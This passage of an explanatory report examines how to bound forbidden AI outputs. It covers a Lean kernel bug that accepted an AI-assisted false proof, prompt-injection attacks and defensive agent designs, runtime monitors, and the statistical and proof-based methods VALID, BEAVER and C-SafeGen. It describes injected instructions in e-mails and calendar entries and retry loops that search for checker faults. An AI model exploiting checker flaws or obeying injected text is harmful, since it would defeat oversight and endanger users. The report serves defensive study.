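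A loop that retries until a checker accepts is effectively also a search for faults in the checker. Lean limits this risk by using a small program, the kernel, for the final check. Even so, in July 2026 the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, because the kernel was missing a check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug was reported. But nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the false proof, because the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug.

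Lean now comes with several kernels, including one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and that the compiler and the other software running con-leche work correctly. To guard against faults in that software, the developers translated con-leche into another programming language, and users can run both versions.

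Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche with AI, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being told to. That is reassuring about Lean, which has had years of scrutiny, but an office's home-made checker has had much less, and a model may get past it by accident.

Checking can itself be risky, because compiling AI-written Lean code can run commands on the computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do no damage, before he tried to compile it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the volunteers ran their final checks on an export that contained only the steps of the proof and no commands.

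### Choosing among predefined actions

An assistant that acts through software tools may read e-mails or web pages in which a stranger has placed instructions for the model, such as an order to forward the user's files. This is called *prompt injection*, and training does not reliably prevent it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that limit what an injection can achieve. The strictest is the *action-selector pattern*. The designers write a list of tool calls in advance, and the model only translates a request into one or more of them. The model never sees the results. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to a customer's last order or direct her to the page for changing her password. The software sends the link straight to the customer, so text hidden in the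 order record never reaches the model.

If the model makes a single choice from the list, it works like the earlier classifier with 541 outputs, except that it chooses an action instead of a sentence. The customer's message can still make it choose the wrong action. That does little harm if each action uses only the customer's own permissions, because the worst she can do is cancel her own order.

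The pattern rules out any task where one step depends on the result of another. Suppose a claimant writes, "If my payment hasn't arrived, book me an appointment." The assistant can look up the payment, but it can't see the result, so it can't decide whether to book. The office could write a combined action that looks up the payment and books an appointment if the payment hasn't arrived. Ordinary code would then make the decision, but staff would have to anticipate every such combination. The pattern suits a service desk with a few dozen routine requests much better than an assistant that has to investigate why a payment failed.

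The *plan-then-execute pattern* is less strict. The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. It may see the results afterwards but can't change the list, so an injection can't add a new action. The model also can't switch to another tool if the planned one turns out to be useless.

### Stopping a running program

Some agents write programs and run them, and nobody can list those programs in advance. No checker can always determine from a program's text whether it will perform a harmful action. But Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks each action just before the program takes it can prevent every action on a list of forbidden actions, without ever stopping a program that takes none of them.

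The program that runs another program P and then deletes a file shows why. The monitor lets the program run and only has to compare each action with a list before it takes effect. If P finishes, the monitor detects the request to delete the file and stops the program. If P never finishes, the program never tries to delete anything, so the monitor doesn't have to work out in advance whether P will finish.

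The rule can also take earlier actions into account, as long as a program can decide whether the sequence so far breaks it. The benefits office could forbid a second booking for the same claimant, or any e-mail to an outside address once the agent has opened a claimant's file. A monitor can only stop the agent, so it can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as every claimant getting a reply.

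The proof assumes that the monitor detects every action and can stop it in time. Suppose the agent may save files to a shared folder, and another program e-mails the folder's contents to claimants every night. A monitor that watches only the agent will detect the saved file but not the e-mail. Stopping a program partway can also do harm. If the agent moves an appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one, and the monitor blocks the booking, the claimant has no appointment. It would be safer to offer "move appointment" as a single action that either succeeds completely or changes nothing.

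### What goes into a permitted action

Most tool calls take arguments, the values that specify what the tool should do. If the office permits the action "send a letter to the claimant" and lets the model write the letter, it has permitted every possible letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then write one e-mail to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can change all of the e-mail's content, though not the plan or the address.

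An exact monitor doesn't close this gap. Amer and colleagues show that no monitor can exactly enforce a rule against delivering certain strings if no program can decide which strings are forbidden. The monitored action, such as sending a letter or saving a file, is ordinary, and the harm is in the contents. If the file is a program that someone later runs under another monitor, that monitor can still catch a forbidden action, but no comparable check can stop a claimant from believing a letter.

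Arguments therefore need their own permitted set, as template slots do. An appointment number can have the right number of digits but still belong to someone else. Before cancelling an appointment, the software should therefore confirm that it belongs to the logged-in user. For a payment, the software can compare the amount with the office's own calculator result.

When a model has to read untrusted documents, designers can limit what it outputs. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, a separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the copy to wrongly count it as an invoice, but it can't pass on any instructions. Another design keeps the untrusted text in storage and gives the model that chooses the actions only a pointer to it, as in Glukhov and colleagues' templates. This protects the choice of actions but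 not the person who receives the text.

If an argument has to be free text, the remaining option is for a person to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A claimant will probably read a single booking before confirming it, but an official who has to approve 200 letters a day may not read them all.

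## Measuring and bounding the chance of a forbidden output

An office that uses a mask or a check still needs evidence that it works, and one that relies on instructions or training needs to know how often they fail. Either office can send the system many requests and count the failures. Researchers have also developed ways to calculate an upper limit on the chance of a forbidden output, but these limits cover less than they may seem to.

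### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the benefits office sends its assistant 3,000 requests and every reply is in the permitted set. The assistant may still fail sometimes. If it fails on each request independently with probability q, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 3,000 and q = 0.001. So either the failure rate is below 0.1%, or the test produced a result that had at most about a 5% chance of occurring. In general, if n independent requests produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives about 3.7/n for no failures, because it reserves half of the 5% chance of error for a lower limit.

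If the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, the office would need about 11 million test requests (three years' worth) without a failure to show that the assistant fails at most once a year. A program could compare that many replies with a list of 541, but people couldn't read them all.

The limit also holds only for the mix of requests in the test. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is of a kind that always causes a failure. A test with 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, the office would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but anyone who discovered that kind of request could get a forbidden reply every time.

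The requests have to be independent, so the office learns less from 100 questions each reworded in 30 ways than from 3,000 messages drawn at random from its records. The settings also have to match those of the real service. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to a single prompt, they found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.

Amer and colleagues recommend giving a rule about meaning a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. To measure the rate for an adversary, the office should count attackers rather than messages, because an attacker learns from each failed attempt and so their messages aren't independent trials. If 30 hired testers each spend a day trying to get a forbidden reply, and none succeeds in 20,000 messages between them, the office can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such testers would succeed in a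 day.

### What to count

An office should measure wrong answers and requests passed to staff unnecessarily, as well as failures to stay in the set. For example, the earlier classifier with a threshold had a list that held a good answer to 850 of 1,000 requests. It answered 760, 20 of them wrongly, and passed the other 240 to staff, including 100 that it could have answered.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
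|---|---|---|
| Replies outside the set | 0 of 1,000 replies | 0% (below 0.3% with 95% confidence) |
| Valid but wrong answers | 20 of 760 answers | 2.6% |
| Coverage (requests with a good answer on the list) | 850 of 1,000 requests | 85% |
| False rejections | 100 of 840 good choices | 12% |

The 840 good choices are the 740 right answers that the system sent and the 100 that the threshold blocked. In the other 10 of the 850 cases, the system sent a wrong answer even though the list contained a good one. The office should publish all four figures together, because it could eliminate wrong answers by passing every message to staff.

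A program can count replies outside the set, but people have to judge other kinds of error, so those samples will be smaller and the results less exact. With 20 wrong answers out of 760, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6% and 4%. To estimate false rejections, the office has to keep the blocked replies and have staff read a random sample.

If the assistant uses a mask or a final check, a single reply outside the set means the software has a fault. Testers should check the messages that claimants actually receive, using a separately written program, because the original program would repeat its own mistakes.

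### A limit that holds for every prompt

A health service that wants its chatbot to answer only medical questions can't list the permitted answers or write a grammar for them. For such cases, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* proposes VALID, a method that replaces the membership test with a small language model.

A strong general-purpose model, L, drafts a reply y to the prompt x. A second model, G, called the guide, has learned only from text in the permitted domain. The guide calculates how probable the draft is as a piece of such text, without seeing the prompt. The software releases the draft only if

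log₂ (L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N,

where N is the number of tokens in the draft and k is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the draft fails, L writes another. After T failed drafts, the system declines to answer.

Both models assign a fairly high probability to a normal medical answer, so the ratio is small. If a prompt gets L to write instructions for tax fraud, L assigns them a high probability, but the guide assigns them a tiny one because it wasn't trained on anything similar. The ratio is then huge, and the system rejects the draft.

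For any prompt x and any string y, the probability that the system releases y is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

To prove the limit, suppose first that L writes only one draft in reply to a prompt x. If the string y fails the comparison, the system never releases it in reply to x. If y passes, the probability that L drafts it, L(y | x), is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Each further draft adds at most the same amount, which gives the factor T. The prompt x doesn't appear in the formula, so no prompt can raise the limit.

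For a string of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1, 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰. If the guide gives the string an average probability of 2⁻¹² per token, G(y) is 2⁻²⁴⁰ and the limit is 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. If the guide gives it 2⁻⁴ per token, G(y) is 2⁻⁸⁰ and the formula gives 2²⁰, or about a million. No probability exceeds 1, so this limit restricts nothing. That is desirable for a medical answer, but it also happens with any forbidden string to which the guide gives a high enough probability. With k = 5 and one draft, the limit has an effect only if the guide's average probability is below 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32, per token.

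The comparison makes attacks harder because the attacker has to find a prompt that makes L unlikely to give the wanted reply, then hope that L gives it anyway. Suppose the attacker wants the system to write "The cow drinks milk", an example from the paper, and the system rejects this reply to the prompt "What does a cow drink?" Telling L to repeat the sentence makes L more likely to write it, which raises the ratio, so the system will reject it again. A vaguer prompt, such as "Which animal drinks milk?", may get the sentence past the comparison, but only because L is unlikely to write it.

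### VALID on medical questions

The researchers tested VALID with Llama 3 8B as the strong model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a medical research dataset, and then on Llama's answers to similar questions. Training took about two hours on eight processors. The sampled forbidden strings were answers to general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography.

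With a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of the medical answers, the upper limit on the chance of output was below 10⁻¹⁰ for at least 95% of the forbidden answers. Requiring a limit of 10⁻⁵ or less for every forbidden answer in the sample raised the false rejection rate to 15%.

The researchers also measured how the restriction affected scores on PubMedQA's test questions.

| Limit for every forbidden answer in the sample | Score |
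|---|---|
| No restriction | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A question counted as right if Llama chose correctly among yes, no and maybe, and VALID would have released the full reference answer supplied with the test. The scores therefore measure how often VALID blocks a good reference answer, not the quality of the system's own replies.

VALID did much worse on a set of medical exam questions, scoring 37.1% with a limit of 1, which provides no guarantee, and 14.1% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide gave many of the exam answers low probabilities because they differed from the research questions it was trained on. A health service would need to train its guide on the kinds of answers its patients ask for, or VALID would reject many of them as off-topic.

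Letting Llama write up to five drafts roughly halved the false rejections at most thresholds. It also multiplies the limit by five, but this hardly matters when the limit is 10⁻¹⁰.

VALID uses the guide model only to judge outputs, because a small model trained only on the domain writes poorly. In a toy number-sorting task, such a model produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a more general model.

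### One string or the whole set

VALID limits the chance of each forbidden string separately. An operator usually cares about the chance of getting any forbidden string, which can be far higher. If a sentence about tax fraud has 20 places where either of two words would do, it has about a million versions. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each version, the limits add up to more than 10, so the system could write one of these versions every time without exceeding any limit.

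The paper gets this point wrong in an example. It recommends a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for each string in a service that handles ten requests a second, where one forbidden reply a year from a given sample is acceptable. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so that limit is strict enough for any one string. But if the sample contains 10,000 strings, the limits together would allow about 3,000 forbidden replies a year.

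The paper also acknowledges that nobody can add up the limits for all forbidden strings, because there are too many and no one can describe the set exactly. Even if someone could, the total would be too large to be useful. For strings of 20 tokens with k = 5, it equals 2¹⁰⁰ × T times the guide's chance of writing something forbidden, so the guide would have to do so less than once in 10³⁰ attempts for the total to fall below 1.

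A threshold that didn't depend on length would solve this problem, but it would also reject good answers. Suppose the system released a draft only if L's probability for it was at most 1,000 times the guide's. The system's total chance of releasing anything forbidden would then be at most 1,000 × T times the guide's chance of writing something forbidden. The operator could estimate the guide's chance by sampling from it, and an attacker could not change that chance because the guide takes no prompt. However, if L gives each token of a good answer twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio passes 1,000 at the tenth token and the system rejects the answer. VALID raises the threshold with length to let longer answers through, so it no longer usefully limits the total chance of releasing a forbidden output.

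Another weakness is that the researchers chose the threshold so that the forbidden answers in their sample would meet the target. Other forbidden strings may have higher limits. They also removed answers that weren't clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", which could describe a disease. An operator could draw a fresh sample of 3,000 forbidden strings. If all of them met the target, with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of strings from the same source would miss it, but an attacker would look for one of those.

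The limit holds for every prompt because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this also makes the guide unreliable on some replies. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax chatbot to someone who asks how often to file a return, but the guide would treat it the same way as an answer to "How often should I shower?" The researchers suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide can detect the word "shower".

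A small guide also cannot reliably distinguish a true sentence from a similar false one. For example, "Send proof of rent within 7 days" looks as much like benefits advice as the correct "within 28 days". VALID can keep an assistant on its subject, but the limit does not protect against wrong advice on that subject.

### Searching through a model's replies

Another approach is to fix one prompt and examine the replies the model could give to it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches these replies, starting with the most probable, and calculates a lower and an upper limit on the chance that a reply to the prompt obeys a given rule.

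The possible replies form a tree, as in constrained decoding, except that every token in the vocabulary is a branch. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable text it has not yet processed. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If the text is a finished reply, a program checks whether it obeys the rule. The lower limit is the total probability of the finished replies that passed, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

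In the paper's example, a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a folder, and the rule forbids commands that delete files, among other things. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found three replies that pass, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one that fails, with a probability of 0.09. The replies it hasn't examined have a total probability of 0.33, so the chance of an acceptable reply is between 0.58 and 0.91.

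The limits are correct whenever the operator stops the search, because every possible reply either has been finished and counted or continues exactly one of the unexamined beginnings. The search normally stops when every unexamined beginning has a probability below a chosen tolerance, which was 0.08 in the example. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

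They tested five models on 300 prompts for each of three rules. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt "risky" if BEAVER proved the chance of an acceptable reply was below 90%, and "safe" if it proved the chance was at least 90%. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-12B. For comparison, they drew replies at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones.

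| Rule | Longest reply | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with random replies | Runs per prompt (BEAVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real e-mail addresses | 16 tokens | 145 | 151 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| No insecure code | 32 tokens | 117 | 59 | 124 | 174 | 1,085 |
| No toxic text | 32 tokens | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 | 595 |

The comparison in which BEAVER looks much better than random sampling on toxic text understates what sampling can do. An ordinary statistical test counts how many replies fail, without adding up their probabilities. If 14 of 20 random replies are toxic, the failure rate is almost certainly above 10%. Generating twenty replies of 32 tokens takes 640 runs of the model, about as many as BEAVER needed. For such a coarse question, BEAVER's main advantage is that its answer is certain.

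Showing that failures are very rare is harder. On the insecure code task with Qwen3-4B, a tolerance of 0.01 left 39% of the probability unexamined and took about 220 runs per prompt. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 took about 6,100 runs and still left 15% unexamined. BEAVER therefore can't show that a model writing free text breaks a rule less than once in a million replies. It would do better with a model that nearly always sends one of 541 approved replies word for word, because a few replies would account for almost all the probability.

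The search also needs the model's token probabilities, so only the developer can run it unless the weights are public. Its bounds apply to a temperature of 1 and to the maximum reply length used in the test. The checker can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but its mistakes carry over into BEAVER's bounds. In the toxicity test, the checker was a classifier that counted a reply as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more.

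The limits for single prompts can also support a statistical claim about many prompts. On the code task, BEAVER found 155 of 300 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, which implies with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the prompts in the collection they came from are risky. This is weak evidence about the risk for ordinary programmers, who don't add hostile instructions to their requests.

For models that write out their working before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues fixed the working and searched through the answers that could follow it. In 164 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had drafted code in its working that passed the security check, but in 80 of these the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. Often the draft had stopped before the line that made the answer insecure. A check on a model's working therefore can't replace a check on its answer.

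Nazeri and colleagues also search a model's replies to one prompt, but they look only for harmful ones. They compare the model's internal values for harmful and harmless replies, then use the difference to steer the search towards harm. The probabilities of the harmful replies they find add up to a lower limit on the chance of harm. This limit is correct even if the steering works badly, because it counts only replies the search has found. The method can prove that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but can't prove that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on 50 toxicity prompts with Gemma-3-12B, giving it the same budget as BEAVER. It identified 20 risky prompts, while BEAVER identified 47.

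### A limit that depends on a classifier

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates a limit for a whole system from its behaviour on sample requests. The system includes a safety classifier, which scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

The classifier also guides the writing. Whenever the model seems to have finished a claim, usually at the end of a sentence or line, the classifier scores the text so far. If the score is too high, the software deletes the last claim and has the model write another. If the model gets stuck, the software slightly disturbs the model's stored internal values to make it write something different.

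To calculate the limit, the operator runs the system on n sample requests, averages the scores, and adds a margin for chance. If every score is zero, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence, the same as for a test without failures. With 1,000 requests and an average score of 0.02, the limit is a little over 0.03.

An operator who tries many settings may find one that looks safe by luck, so Kang and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error among the settings. With 20 settings and an overall confidence of 95%, each gets a 0.25% chance of error, and the limit for a test without failures doubles to about 6/n.

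Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on two standard collections of harmful requests, adding strings of characters designed to get past a model's training. C-SafeGen had a lower average risk than five other methods, and every setting it approved for a risk limit of 0.10 stayed below that limit. It took about seven seconds per reply, or under five when it stored and reused the classifier's earlier calculations. Writing ten replies and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds. Kang and colleagues don't report the confidence level or how many sample requests they used to calculate the limits, so readers can't check how much margin the limits include.

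Kang and colleagues prove a limit on the average risk across requests, although they word the guarantee as if it covered each reply. An average risk of 0.10 could mean that every request carries a small risk, or that one request in ten always produces a harmful reply. The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, and they acknowledge that new kinds of attack could invalidate it.

A greater problem is that the guarantee assumes the classifier's verdicts are correct. If the classifier fails to recognise a kind of harmful reply, the software will let such replies through and the calculation will count them as safe, so a bad classifier could produce a strong guarantee. Kang and colleagues note that the guarantee depends heavily on the classifier's quality. The same formula works with any score between 0 and 1, so an operator could instead have people judge a random sample of replies.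 If they found nothing harmful in 300 replies, the operator could be 95% confident that people would judge fewer than about 1% of all replies harmful.

Rewriting one claim at a time doesn't always give the same mix of replies as discarding every unsafe reply and starting again, although Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that it does. Suppose a model begins half of its replies with sentence A and half with sentence B. After A, the next sentence is always safe, but after B it is safe only one time in ten. Discarding whole replies would leave ten beginning with A for every one beginning with B, while rewriting only the second sentence would leave equal numbers of each. Token masks cause the same distortion at the level of tokens. The safety limit doesn't depend on the theorem, because it comes from scores for the replies that the system produced.

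### Comparing the guarantees

Amer and colleagues ask anyone who gives assurances about an AI system to distinguish what they have proved, what they have measured, and what they only expect. VALID and BEAVER provide proofs, while C-SafeGen and ordinary tests provide measurements.

| Method | What it limits | For which prompts | Who or what judges | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Share of replies that fail | Requests like those in the test | A program or people | Usually 95% |
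| VALID | Chance of each single string | Every prompt | A small model trained on the domain | Proved |
| BEAVER | Chance that a reply breaks the rule | One prompt at a time | Any consistent checking program | Proved |
| C-SafeGen | Average risk score | Requests like those in the sample | A safety classifier | Depends on the operator's choice |

None of these methods can guarantee that the chance of any forbidden reply is small for every prompt, and combining them doesn't help much. For instance, BEAVER could examine the 100 most common requests to a medical chatbot, but an attacker would send a different one.

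The most useful method depends on the harm. If a health service fears that its chatbot might repeat a particular password from its training data, a bound on the chance of that one string is nearly enough, though it wouldn't cover the chatbot spelling the password backwards. If a developer wants to know whether a model will leak addresses in response to a known attack, BEAVER can often answer this in a few dozen runs. If the health service wants to know how often patients receive harmful advice, it needs people to read a random sample of real replies.
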